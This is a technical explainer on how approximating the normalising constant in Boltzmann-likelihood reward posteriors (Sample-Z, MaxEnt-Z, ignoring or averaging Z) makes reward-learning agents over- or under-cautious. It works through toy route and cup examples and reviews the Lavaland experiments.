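# How approximation error in reward posteriors distorts an agent's caution

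## Reward posteriors, normalising constants and caution

A reward posterior is a probability distribution over reward functions. An agent computes one to work out what a person wants from what they did, such as demonstrating a task, and then plans with the whole distribution instead of a single best guess. The method belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour.

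One reason to keep a distribution over rewards is that behaviour almost never determines a unique reward. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so it fits every demonstration. Another reason is safety. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tie their method to three principles that Stuart Russell proposed in 2019: an AI's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should start out uncertain about what those are, and human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. An agent built this way can avoid an action because some plausible reward penalises it, even if the most likely reward does not. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*,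 give the example of a car that should slow down or change lanes when it detects an unfamiliar object on the road. A robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern can be less cautious, because a mistake would do much less harm.

The agent's caution depends on the probabilities it assigns to possible rewards, and calculating these exactly requires a normalising constant that usually can't be computed. Designers get round this by ignoring the constant, estimating it, sampling in a way that avoids it, or fitting a simpler distribution. Any of these can shift probability towards or away from the rewards that would make the agent hold back.

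### Worlds without a reward

Most of this work describes the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores the states. An agent that has all four can look for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that collects the most reward. In reward inference, the agent starts with only the first three. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, call these three components a world model.

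To make the missing part learnable, researchers usually suppose that the reward is a weighted sum. A trajectory, written ξ, is a sequence of states and actions. Its features, φ(ξ), are the counts or measurements that describe it. The reward weights, w, are the unknown numbers saying how much each feature is worth, and the reward of the trajectory is

w·φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

Ziebart and colleagues applied this to taxi drivers. They collected more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh and described each route by 22 features, including the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They then inferred the weights that best accounted for the drivers' choices. With those weights, one can also calculate the reward of a route that no driver took.

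This is why weights are useful outside the demonstrations, but they can also fail there. If a feature never appeared on the training map, the person's behaviour there gives no evidence about its weight. For this reason, Lavaland, the gridworld in which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method, has lava only on the test map. Weights also fail when the features cannot express what the person cares about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention terrain coded by its RGB colour values, where probably no weighted sum comes close to the true reward.

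### How a choice becomes evidence

To learn about w from a choice, the agent needs a model of how people choose. The usual one lets people make mistakes, with expensive mistakes rarer than cheap ones. The probability that a person with weights w picks trajectory ξ is

P(ξ | w) = exp(β w·φ(ξ)) / Z(w)

This is the Boltzmann likelihood, after the distribution of the same shape in physics. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly the person favours higher-reward choices. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always pick the best option. The denominator is the normaliser, or partition function:

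Z(w) = Σ exp(β w·φ(ξ′)), summed over every ξ′ the person could have chosen

The alternatives in the sum make up the choice set. When they form a continuum, as with the possible motions of a robot arm, the sum becomes an integral.

The normalising constant Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to one, and it also measures how much reward the alternatives offered. A route that scores well under w is weak evidence for w if every other route scores just as well.

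*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives this formula by assuming only that a person's choices are, on average, within a margin ε of the best. A wider margin gives a lower β. The derivation makes the formula a sensible default, but it is not evidence that people choose this way.

Reward inference still uses two forms of the likelihood. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced the form for single actions. Its exponent is the action's Q-value, the total reward expected from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards, and its normaliser sums over the actions available in that state. A year later, Ziebart and colleagues applied the likelihood to whole paths. The two forms can assign different probabilities to the same routes. Suppose three routes of equal reward lead from A to B, and two of them share their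 first stretch of road. The path form gives each route a probability of one third. The action form splits the first junction evenly, so the lone route gets one half and the other two get a quarter each. The path form fits the weighted-sum reward directly and makes the problem with Z(w) easiest to see.

### Ten routes

In a small example, a training map has ten routes to a destination. Five are safe and have reward 0. The other five each cross one hazard. The agent considers two hypotheses about the person, "indifferent" (weight 0 on the hazard) and "averse" (weight −4). The prior odds are even and β is 1. The person takes one of the safe routes.

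If the person is indifferent, all ten routes have reward 0, so each adds exp(0) = 1 to the sum and Z is 10. The chance of seeing this safe route is then 1/10. If the person is averse, each hazardous route adds only exp(−4), about 0.018, so Z is 5 + 5 × 0.018 = 5.09 and the chance of seeing the route is 1/5.09, or 0.196. The evidence favours "averse" by 10/5.09, or 1.96 to 1. With even prior odds, the exact probability of "averse" is 1.96/2.96 = 0.66.

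The chosen route has reward 0 under both hypotheses, so the numerator of the likelihood is 1 in both cases and the likelihoods differ only through Z(w). Usually the reward of the chosen trajectory also varies with w, but this extreme case isolates the quantity that the shortcuts change.

Each further demonstration of a safe choice multiplies the odds by 1.96. If the person takes five safe routes, choosing separately each time, the odds of "averse" are 1.96⁵, or about 29 to 1, which is a probability of 0.97.

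### Two constants, and only one cancels

With K separate demonstrations, Bayes' rule gives

P(w | D) = P(w) · exp(β w·Σφ(ξᵢ)) / [Z(w)ᴷ · P(D)]

where D is the set of demonstrations. There are two awkward quantities in the denominator. P(D) is the posterior's own constant, the total over every possible w, and it is a single number. Z(w) comes from the model of the person and takes a different value for each w.

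Statisticians have long had a way to live with the first. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm wanders through the possible weights. Standing at w, it proposes a nearby w′, computes the ratio of the two posterior densities, and moves with that probability (or with certainty, if the ratio is above one). Over a long run, the share of time it spends in any region matches the region's posterior probability. If proposals are as likely in one direction as in the other, the ratio is

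[P(w′) / P(w)] · exp(β (w′ − w)·Σφ(ξᵢ)) · [Z(w) / Z(w′)]ᴷ

P(D) appeared above and below the line and has gone. Z(w) and Z(w′) are different numbers, so they stay.

The ten-route example is small enough to run by hand. After one safe demonstration, suppose the sampler proposes the other hypothesis at every step. The acceptance ratio from "indifferent" to "averse" is 10/5.09 = 1.96, so the sampler always moves. The ratio in the other direction is 0.51, so it moves about half the time. In the long run it spends 66% of its steps at "averse", which matches the exact posterior, but it can do this only because it was given both values of Z.

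Because Z is raised to the power K, an error in Z that differs between hypotheses distorts the odds more with each additional demonstration from the person. If an estimate of Z is right for one hypothesis and 10% too high for the other, it distorts the odds by a factor of 1.1 after one demonstration and 1.61 after five.

The second constant is easy to overlook. Ramachandran and Amir fold everything into one symbol, Z′, and remark that it is hard to compute but that their samplers need only the ratio of densities at two points. P(D) cancels in that ratio, but the sum over actions in their likelihood does not, because the Q-values in that sum change with the reward. Later papers, such as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024), write the sum out in full. A related problem may also cause confusion, since *Algorithms for Models with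 Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Haran, Kang and Park, 2026) notes that simulating data from a model of this kind with fixed parameters does not require the normaliser. An agent that already had w and wanted to imitate the person's routes would compare two routes under the same w, so Z(w) would cancel. It does not cancel when the agent infers w, because inference compares different values of w.

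Z(w) is much harder to compute in some problems than in others. On a grid with four possible moves per step, thirty steps allow 4³⁰ sequences of moves, around 10¹⁸. Haran and colleagues give the classic example from physics, the Ising model of magnetism, in which each of n particles points up or down and the sum has 2ⁿ terms. For 300 particles that is more than 2 × 10⁹⁰. The structure of the problem sometimes makes the sum manageable. When rewards add up state by state and the states are few enough to list, Ziebart and colleagues compute the sum by working backwards one step at a time, without enumerating the paths. This listing is impossible for a robot arm moving through continuous space. Inverse reward design is harder still, because the evidence is a reward function that a designer wrote by hand. Z(w) then sums over all the reward functions the designer might have written, and each term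 requires solving a planning problem. In all these cases, a standard sampler must compute Z(w′) afresh for each w′ it proposes.

Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay named such posteriors "doubly intractable" in *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* (2006), because a sampler reaches the right answer only after infinitely many steps and each step requires an infeasible calculation. For some models, their exchange algorithm avoids this calculation by using simulated data to make the normalisers cancel. In *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023), Hoegerman and Losey apply the term to robots that learn from people. The robot would have to consider every trajectory the person could have provided and every reward they could have had in mind.

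### From a posterior to a plan

A posterior does nothing until a planning rule turns it into a choice. Three rules recur in this literature.

- Expected-value planning picks the plan with the highest average reward over the posterior, which for weighted-sum rewards is the same as planning with the average weights.
- Worst-case planning draws a set of samples from the posterior and picks the plan whose lowest reward across those samples is highest.
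- CVaR planning, short for conditional value at risk, picks the plan with the best average return over the worst given fraction of cases, for instance the worst 5%.

The agent now moves from the ten-route map to a new one, where it faces a single decision. The direct road crosses a hazard of the same kind and saves s units of reward compared with a safe detour. Crossing is worth s if the person is indifferent to the hazard and s − 4 if they are averse. If p is the probability that they are averse, the expected value of crossing is s − 4p, so an expected-value planner detours when 4p exceeds s.

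| Safe demonstrations | Exact probability of "averse" | Detours when s is below | At s = 2.4 | At s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | crosses | crosses |
| 1 | 0.66 | 2.65 | detours | crosses |
| 5 | 0.97 | 3.87 | detours | detours |

### Too bold, too timid, compared with what?

An agent is over-cautious if it avoids more than the same planner would avoid given the exact posterior, and under-cautious if it avoids less. An error in the posterior makes the agent over- or under-cautious only when it moves the planner across a decision threshold. For the agent that has seen one demonstration, the exact value is 0.66. If an approximation gives 0.5 instead, the agent crosses at s = 2.4 where it should have detoured, and is under-cautious. If the approximation gives 0.8, the agent detours whenever s is below 3.2, so at s = 3 it detours where it should have crossed, and is over-cautious.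 At s = 2.4 the estimate of 0.8 makes no difference, because 0.66 and 0.8 both lead to the detour.

Overconfidence can make an agent more timid or bolder, depending on which hypothesis it is overconfident in. In the example, the agent at 0.8 is surer than the evidence warrants, and it is the more timid one.

The definition also holds the planning rule fixed. At s = 3, a worst-case planner detours if any of its samples has weight −4, because crossing would then score −1. An expected-value planner with the same posterior crosses. The worst-case planner is more cautious, but it is not over-cautious if it would also have detoured with the exact posterior. Brown and colleagues are criticising the rule itself when they call worst-case methods overly conservative. The definition does not depend on the outcome either. If the person turns out to be averse, the expected-value planner that crossed at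 s = 3 has made a loss, but it made the same choice it would have made with the exact posterior.

The comparison needs an exact posterior, or something very close to one, which researchers can get only in small problems. Hoegerman and Losey use a toy task in which a robot arm holds a cup and there are only two candidate rewards. This lets them evaluate Z(w) numerically and report how far each shortcut's belief is from the exact one. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues run a slow sampler on 100 random gridworlds of 64 squares, treat its 5,000 samples as the true posterior, and compare policies that use the same planning rule with different posteriors. Both are the right kind of comparison, but the first measures beliefs and the second measures returns, which are only indirect evidence about caution.

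So far the exact posterior has been the standard, but it is exact only for the stated prior and the stated model of the person, and that model may be wrong. Approximation error is the gap between the computed posterior and the exact one. Model error is the gap between the person's assumed and real behaviour, and more computation cannot reduce it. *Human irrationality*, a 2021 paper, gives the example of a person who plans only a few steps ahead and heads for the one reward within that horizon. An agent that assumes Boltzmann choice infers that the reward beyond the horizon cannot be much better, although the person never considered it. In the paper's simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality damaged inference far more than irrationality that the agent modelled correctly. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) gives a more encouraging result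 for small mistakes. It shows that, under mild assumptions about real behaviour, the error in the inferred reward grows at most linearly with the distance between the assumed and true models of the person. The two results are compatible because mistaking a short-sighted person for a far-sighted one is not a small mistake.

Model error can also come from the choice set. Jeon and colleagues warn that the designer may get this set wrong, because nobody observes which alternatives people have in mind when they demonstrate a task. Suppose the person on the ten-route map had only heard of the five safe routes. Z would then be 5 under both hypotheses, the demonstration would carry no information about the hazard, and the right probability of "averse" would be 0.5. The agent that computes 0.66 has no approximation error, but at s = 2.4 it makes a detour that the evidence does not support. An agent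 whose shortcut happened to give 0.5 would cross. It would count as under-cautious by the definition above, even though crossing is the right choice under a correct model of the person.

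## The view that a rough normaliser is enough: inverse reward design

In inverse reward design, the agent learns from a designer's choice of reward function. The designer writes one, tests it in a training environment, and hands it over once the agent behaves well there. The choice set is every reward function the designer might have written instead, which makes the normaliser unusually hard to compute. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who introduced the method, used two quick approximations, and their simulated robot still mostly avoided lava that the designer had forgotten to penalise. If that result is typical, a cautious agent does not need an accurate normaliser.

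### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the written reward a proxy because it stands in for a true reward that the designer never writes down. Suppose the training map has dirt, grass and a target. The designer picks weights that trade off path length against time spent on grass. The weights may also include a number for lava, but since the map has no lava, any number would have produced the same behaviour. A robot that takes the proxy literally will treat this accidental number as an instruction. Inverse reward design treats the proxy only as evidence about which behaviour is good in the training environment.

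To turn this into a likelihood, let w̃ be the proxy weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer expects a robot with these weights to follow trajectory ξ with probability proportional to exp(w̃·φ(ξ)). Averaging the features over those trajectories gives a vector φ̃, which summarises what the robot does in training. If the true weights are w, that behaviour is worth w·φ̃. A perfect designer would choose the proxy that makes this as high as possible. An imperfect one usually gets close, so the Boltzmann formula applies again, this time to the designer:

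P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ_v) dv, over every proxy v the designer could have written

Here φ_v is the average feature vector that proxy v would produce in training, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior P(w) gives the posterior, up to its own normalising constant. The likelihood depends on the proxy only through φ̃, so two proxies that lead to the same training behaviour provide the same evidence.

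Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red infers that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Inverse reward design also depends on the alternatives, which enter the calculation through Z(w).

Each alternative is expensive, though, because finding φ_v means solving a planning problem, and there are infinitely many proxies.

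### Sample-Z

The first approximation, Sample-Z, replaces the integral with a short sum. The agent draws N proxies at random, solves the training environment for each one, and stores the resulting features φ₁, φ₂, and so on. For each candidate w, it also finds the behaviour that is best under w itself, with features φ_w. The estimate is

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ_w) + Σ exp(β w·φᵢ), summed over the N sampled proxies

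The stored features do not depend on w, so the agent can reuse them and needs to solve only one more planning problem for each new candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues included the candidate's own term because they found it helped.

One printing of the paper gives that term as w·φ_w, omitting the exponential, apparently by mistake. The exponential appears in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' corrected version and in Hadfield-Menell's 2021 thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. Without the exponential, the estimate could be negative.

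The thesis also suggests why the extra term helps. In a sum of exponentials, the largest term is often a reasonable approximation to the whole, and no behaviour scores higher under w than φ_w. If that term dominates, the likelihood becomes

P(w̃ | w) ≈ exp(β (w·φ̃ − w·φ_w))

The quantity in brackets is the negative of the regret, which is the reward lost, as measured by w, when the robot follows the proxy instead of behaving in the best available way. Weights that make the training behaviour optimal get a likelihood of one, and the likelihood of other weights falls as the regret grows. None of the N sampled terms can exceed the largest term, so leaving them out changes the likelihood by a factor of at most N + 1.

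The extra term also protects against unlucky samples. If none of the sampled proxies does well under w, leaving out the term makes the sum much too small, and w looks much too probable.

The ten-route example shows both effects. Suppose the designer chose from ten possible rewards, each sending the robot down a different route, and wrote one that picks a safe route. With β at 1, the exact probability of "averse" is 0.66, as before. Sample-Z draws four of the ten proxies. If two of them pick safe routes and two cross the hazard, Ẑ is 4 + 1 = 5 for "indifferent" and 2 + 2 × 0.018 + 1 = 3.04 for "averse". The odds of "averse" are then 1.65 to 1, a probability of 0.62. If all four cross the hazard, the probability is 0.82. Without the extra 1 in each Ẑ, it would have been 0.98.

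The extra term stabilises the estimate but also biases it. It adds 1 to both totals, which affects the smaller one more. The smaller total belongs to the hypothesis under which more of the alternatives are bad, so the term takes probability away from "averse". If it were the only term, the agent would stay at 0.5, because a safe route has zero regret under both hypotheses. At s = 2.4, that agent would cross where an agent using the exact posterior would detour. The bias shrinks as the sample grows. With 100 draws, half of them safe, the estimate is back to 0.66.

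### MaxEnt-Z

The second approximation drops the alternative proxies and integrates over trajectories:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

Dividing exp(β w·φ̃) by this normaliser gives the same formula as for β ordinary demonstrations, each with features φ̃, and a rationality coefficient of one. The agent solves the training environment using the proxy, computes φ̃, and then runs inverse reinforcement learning as if it had watched β demonstrations of that behaviour. The better it thinks the designer is, the larger β is. Standard methods, such as the backward calculation of Ziebart and colleagues on small maps, can handle the integral in this normaliser.

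Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find it unsurprising that this works, since on their account a proxy is only a statement about good behaviour in training. But the substitution changes what β does. In the exact model, the designer makes one choice, and β measures how carefully they make it. One choice from ten routes, half of them safe, can favour "averse" by at most 2 to 1, however high β is. Under MaxEnt-Z, the evidence keeps growing with β.

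The table gives the probability of "averse" after the designer writes a proxy that picks a safe route. Sample-Z uses two safe proxies and two hazardous ones.

| β | Exact | Sample-Z | MaxEnt-Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

At β = 5, the MaxEnt-Z agent is as sure as if it had seen five separate demonstrations, although the designer wrote only one reward. An expected-value planner using this posterior is over-cautious at s = 3, because it detours where it would cross if it used the exact posterior. The errors may look different in Lavaland, which is a different problem, but this example shows that the two approximations can err in opposite directions on the same evidence.

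### Why the zero point of a feature should not matter

The strongest theoretical argument for these approximations is that, like the exact posterior, they don't change when the same constant is added to a feature's value for every option. This is important because a feature's zero point is usually arbitrary. A programmer could record a safe route and a hazardous one as 0 and 1, or as −1 and 0. The difference between the routes is the same either way, so the agent should draw the same conclusion about the person.

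Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that shifting every feature vector in the training environment by the same amount φ₀ leaves both the exact posterior and the MaxEnt-Z posterior unchanged. Every trajectory gains the same reward, w·φ₀, so the robot behaves as before. The shift multiplies the numerator of the likelihood and every term in the exact Z(w) by exp(β w·φ₀), which cancels. In MaxEnt-Z, the shift multiplies each trajectory's term by exp(w·φ₀), and raising the integral to the power β turns this into the same exp(β w·φ₀). The argument also works for Sample-Z, provided the candidate's own term includes the exponential.

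Without a normaliser, the agent's beliefs depend on how the programmer codes the routes. In the ten-route example, an agent that uses only the numerator gives "averse" a probability of 0.5 when safe routes are coded 0. If they are coded −1, the probability rises to 0.98, because a weight of −4 now gives a safe route a reward of 4. If they are coded +1, the probability falls to 0.02. The choice of code alone can therefore make the agent timid or reckless. With Z(w) included, the probability is 0.66 under all three codings.

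Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the normaliser's role as calibration, which stops weights from gaining probability just by raising the reward of everything. A rough normaliser can do this if it shifts along with the numerator. This is a good reason to have some normaliser, but we can infer much less from it about how accurate the normaliser needs to be, since both 0.62 and 0.97 in the table come from methods that meet this condition.

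Invariance also complicates worst-case planning. The posterior fixes only differences in reward within the training environment, so two sampled weight vectors can agree about every choice there and still assign different absolute rewards. A worst-case planner compares absolute rewards across samples, so the agent first has to subtract a reference value from each sample's rewards. Hadfield-Menell writes that this would be unnecessary with perfect inference, because the arbitrary differences would cancel out, but that they often don't with approximate inference.

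### Lavaland

The experiments used a gridworld in which a robot has to reach a target quickly, stay off grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a robot that optimised the proxy literally with robots that used Sample-Z or MaxEnt-Z to infer a posterior. These robots drew samples from the posterior and planned for the worst case, using a planner that had done well in a preliminary comparison. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

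There were four conditions. The first two gave the robot convenient indicators of terrain type:

- **Negative side effects.** The robot had one indicator each for dirt, grass, target and lava. The designer's proxy had never been tried on lava.
- **Reward hacking.** Two sensors each reported the terrain, and in training they always agreed. At test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other.

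The other two conditions removed the indicators. Each terrain type instead generated a noisy vector of 50 measurements, and no measurement was reserved for lava. The designer intended rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, but had forgotten that lava might exist.

- **Raw observations.** The proxy came from a linear regression, fitted to 1,000 samples of the three familiar terrains, that predicted these rewards directly from the measurements.
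- **Classifier features.** The designer first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and then put the reward on its output. The classifier had no label for lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present the results as a bar chart without printed values. The axis goes up to 40% of runs in the indicator conditions and 80% in the latent ones. Inverse reward design reduced contact with lava in both indicator conditions. A literal robot might drive straight across the lava, while the cautious robots went round it or headed for a target that both sensors recognised. The raw-observation condition gave much the same pattern. This is the paper's most impressive result, because the robot had no lava feature to be uncertain about. It avoided lava because many reward functions that fitted the training behaviour happened to score lava's measurements badly.

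Classifier features were much harder for every method. The literal robot did worse because the classifier had to assign each lava cell to a familiar category, and there was a fair chance that at least one would be classified as a target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that inverse reward design did worse because the training behaviour now came from planning on classified terrain, which is a non-linear function of the measurements. The agent had to find a linear reward that matched this behaviour and also work out how uncertain to be about it. This is partly a problem with the model, so a better estimate of Z(w) would not necessarily fix it.

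### What the lava counts can't settle

The experiment shows that approximate inference followed by worst-case planning avoids more lava than literal planning. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not compute an exact posterior for any of the four conditions, so the experiment can't show whether either approximation made the robot more or less cautious than exact inference would have. They discuss Sample-Z and MaxEnt-Z together and draw no conclusion about which is better.

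The indicator conditions were also unlikely to expose a bad normaliser. In the side-effects condition, the lava indicator is zero throughout training, so the evidence doesn't change the prior on its weight, however the agent computes Z(w). Similarly, in the reward-hacking condition, moving weight from one sensor to the other changes no reward on the training map. The latent conditions are a better test because lava is described by the same 50 measurements as familiar terrain. Training evidence therefore affects how the robot scores lava, and errors in the normaliser could matter.

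The measure cannot detect over-caution, because a robot that refused to move would never touch lava and would get a perfect score. Detecting it would have required recording how often the robot reached the target and how much reward it lost by taking detours. The experiment also changed two things at once, since the literal robot had neither a posterior nor a worst-case planner. Adding a robot that used the same posterior with expected-value planning would have separated the effect of the inference from that of the planner.

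A closer comparison looks feasible, at least with indicators. Ten possible values for each of four weights would give 10,000 proxies, each requiring one planning problem on a small map. Summing over all of them would give a near-exact standard, at least for that grid of weights.

The conference reviewers liked the idea in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' draft more than the experiments. One asked for a real-world problem with a reward written by a human, since the draft's proxy rewards came from simulation. Another asked what to do about the prior, which matters a good deal if it is the main source of the robot's caution about lava.

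### Rewards written by people

Some evidence from real designers came a year later. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) asked people recruited online to write rewards by adjusting sliders, first for a gridworld and then for a robot arm working near a person and a vase. Participants saw the behaviour their rewards were meant to produce. Each participant wrote one reward for all the training environments together and also a separate reward for each environment. The agent treated the separate rewards as independent evidence about a single true reward, using the same model of the designer as inverse reward design.

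Their normaliser, a plain average over sampled proxies without the candidate's own optimum, was even simpler than Sample-Z. Even so, writing separate rewards led to 69.8% less regret on new environments than writing one joint reward, averaged across the two tasks, and took 51.4% less time. Some of this gain may come from the easier writing task rather than the inference. In the study Hadfield-Menell describes in the thesis, applying inverse reward design to the joint gridworld reward also improved it, which is slight evidence that the inference contributes.

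This is good evidence that a rough normaliser can give a useful average reward, but not much evidence about caution. Ratner and colleagues planned with the posterior mean, which, as they acknowledge, ignores uncertainty about the reward. A posterior that was much too narrow or much too wide could have had the same mean, and would then have produced the same plans.

### The pot of gold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out a drawback of their approach. A robot that avoids lava because it is unsure what lava is worth will avoid "a giant pot of gold" for the same reason. Worst-case planning uses only the sampled reward that scores the unfamiliar thing lowest, so the plan doesn't depend on how good the thing might be. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would remedy this.

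The problem persists in later work. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines a similar planner with repeated questions to a human about candidate rewards, so that the agent can learn about new features as it encounters them. Liampas calls the problem "blindness to success" and suggests that more sophisticated planners could reduce it.

Avoiding the gold counts as over-caution here only if the same planner would collect it with the exact posterior. In Lavaland the planner would probably still avoid it, because the exact posterior is just as uncertain about a feature that never appeared in training, and a handful of samples would very likely include one that scores the gold badly. A more accurate normaliser would therefore probably not change the robot's behaviour.

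## The view that shortcuts give wrong beliefs: ignoring, averaging or maximising the normaliser

Hoegerman and Losey are much less relaxed about rough normalisers. They study robots that learn from demonstrations and corrections, and argue that a poor substitute for Z(w) can leave a robot confident in a reward the person doesn't have. They sort earlier methods into three classes by what each one uses in place of Z(w):

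- Ignoring sets Z(w) to 1 for every w.
- Averaging draws N trajectories at random and takes the mean of exp(β w·φ(ξ)) over them.
- Maximising takes the largest value of exp(β w·φ(ξ)) that any trajectory reaches.

Inverse reward design counts as averaging because it uses a mean where Z(w) is a sum. Using the mean does not change the posterior, since the two differ by a factor that is the same for every w, which cancels in Bayes' rule.

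*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) is a clear case of ignoring the normaliser. Its robot turns demonstrations into a starting belief using only the exponentiated reward, then refines that belief by asking the person to choose between trajectories. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), in which a robot learns from a person pushing its arms, is a clear case of maximising it. Losey co-wrote both papers, so the criticism is partly aimed at Losey's own earlier work.

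Other methods fit the classes less well. Hoegerman and Losey list two more papers as ignoring the normaliser, stating that these methods do not explicitly account for it in the likelihood. But both papers use the action form of the likelihood, where the normaliser is a sum over a handful of actions and takes little compute. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that sum out in full. Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, write it as a single symbol, as Ramachandran and Amir did, but their procedure for choosing questions does add up the terms. The notation alone doesn't show what their samplers computed.

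### What the agent believes if it leaves out Z(w)

The exact posterior after K demonstrations has Z(w)ᴷ in its denominator. Deleting that factor is the same as multiplying the exact posterior by it:

P_ignore(w | D) ∝ P(w | D) · Z(w)ᴷ

The agent therefore favours weights with a large Z(w), meaning weights that give high reward to every trajectory, including those the person turned down. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) describes the partition function, here Z(w), as a notion of the average reward over all possible trajectories. A demonstration supports a goal if its reward under that goal exceeds this average, and an agent without Z(w) cannot make that comparison.

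Hoegerman and Losey's first proposition covers the harmless case, in which Z(w) is the same for every w. The extra factor is then a constant, and the agent can ignore it.

Hoegerman and Losey's second proposition gives the condition for this when the reward is a weighted sum of features and every candidate w has length one. They state that Z(w) is constant if and only if the feature vectors of the possible trajectories form a sphere centred on zero. The idea is that changing the direction of w should make no difference, because for every trajectory that scored well before, another scores equally well now. Strictly, the feature vectors have to be spread evenly in all directions, so a solid ball would also work, but a sphere with more trajectories on one side would not. Designers can rarely arrange this. In Hoegerman and Losey's example, a person guides a robot arm while two features record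 its height and orientation. One motion keeps both features near zero and another takes both near one, so the feature vectors have different lengths and don't surround zero.

### Carrying a cup

Hoegerman and Losey illustrate the errors with the cup-holding task mentioned earlier. The person shows the robot arm a single angle s, between 0 (horizontal) and π/2 radians (vertical), and the robot considers two rewards with even prior odds:

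- "Horizontal" pays −5(s + 1), which is −5 at best and about −12.9 at worst.
- "Vertical" pays −(π/2 − s), which is 0 at best and about −1.6 at worst.

Their measure is the belief error, the gap between the probability a shortcut gives and the exact one.

The worst score under "vertical" is higher than the best score under "horizontal", so a robot that ignores Z will prefer "vertical" whatever the person does. Suppose the person holds the cup perfectly horizontal and β is 1. The exact probability of "horizontal" is 0.95, but the robot that ignores Z computes 0.03. A more reliable teacher, represented by a higher β, makes the robot more certain of the wrong answer because β multiplies the gap between the two rewards. At β = 5, the exact probability is above 0.999 and the robot's is practically zero.

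The example is a hard case for ignoring Z because its two rewards are on very different scales. Adding 5 to the "horizontal" reward at every angle would remove most of the error without changing what the person wants. The accuracy of ignoring Z therefore depends on where the designer sets each reward's zero point.

### Counting hazards or counting safe routes

The same weakness appears in the ten-route example, where an agent that ignores Z can give "averse" a probability of 0.50 or 0.98, depending only on how the programmer codes the routes (see the earlier discussion of shift invariance). The exact probability is 0.66. The agent reaches 0.50 if the feature counts hazards and an averse person's weight is −4, and 0.98 if the feature records whether a route is hazard-free and the weight is +4.

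The general rule explains the difference. When the programmer counts hazards, Z is 10 for "indifferent" and 5.09 for "averse", so leaving Z out multiplies the odds of "indifferent" by 1.96, which exactly cancels the evidence. When the programmer counts hazard-free routes, "averse" assigns a reward of 4 to half the routes, so its Z rises to 278, while Z for "indifferent" is still 10. Leaving Z out then multiplies the odds of "averse" by 27.8.

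The coding also limits what the agent can learn. If the agent counts hazards, a safe route leaves the odds of "averse" unchanged and a hazardous route cuts them to about a fiftieth, so no demonstration can raise the probability of "averse" above its starting value. If it counts hazard-free routes, no demonstration can lower that probability. When a person drives straight across a hazard, the probability should fall to 0.03, but this agent leaves it at 0.50.

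With expected-value planning on the new map, the agent that counts hazards is under-cautious. It crosses at s = 2.4, where it would detour under the exact posterior. The agent that counts hazard-free routes is over-cautious, since it detours at s = 3, where it would cross under the exact posterior. More demonstrations don't help the first agent. After five safe routes, the exact probability is 0.97 and the right choice is to detour at both values of s, but the agent's probability is still 0.50 and it still crosses at both.

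Centring the feature isn't enough to fix the problem. Coding safe routes as −0.5 and hazardous ones as +0.5 gives 0.88. Coding them as −0.17 and 0.83 would give 0.66, but a programmer would have to work out both values of Z to find those numbers.

### Averaging over three routes

Averaging removes the dependence on coding but makes the result depend on chance. Suppose the agent draws three of the ten routes at random, with replacement, and uses the mean of their terms in place of Z. For "indifferent", every term is 1, so the mean is always 1. For "averse", the mean depends on how many of the three draws are hazardous routes.

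| Hazardous draws | Chance | "Averse" after 1 safe demonstration | At s = 2.4 | At s = 3 | "Averse" after 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0.50 | crosses | crosses | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 0.60 | crosses | crosses | 0.88 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 0.74 | detours | crosses | 0.995 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.98 | detours | detours | above 0.999 |
| Average | | 0.69 | | | 0.89 |
| Exact | | 0.66 | detours | crosses | 0.97 |

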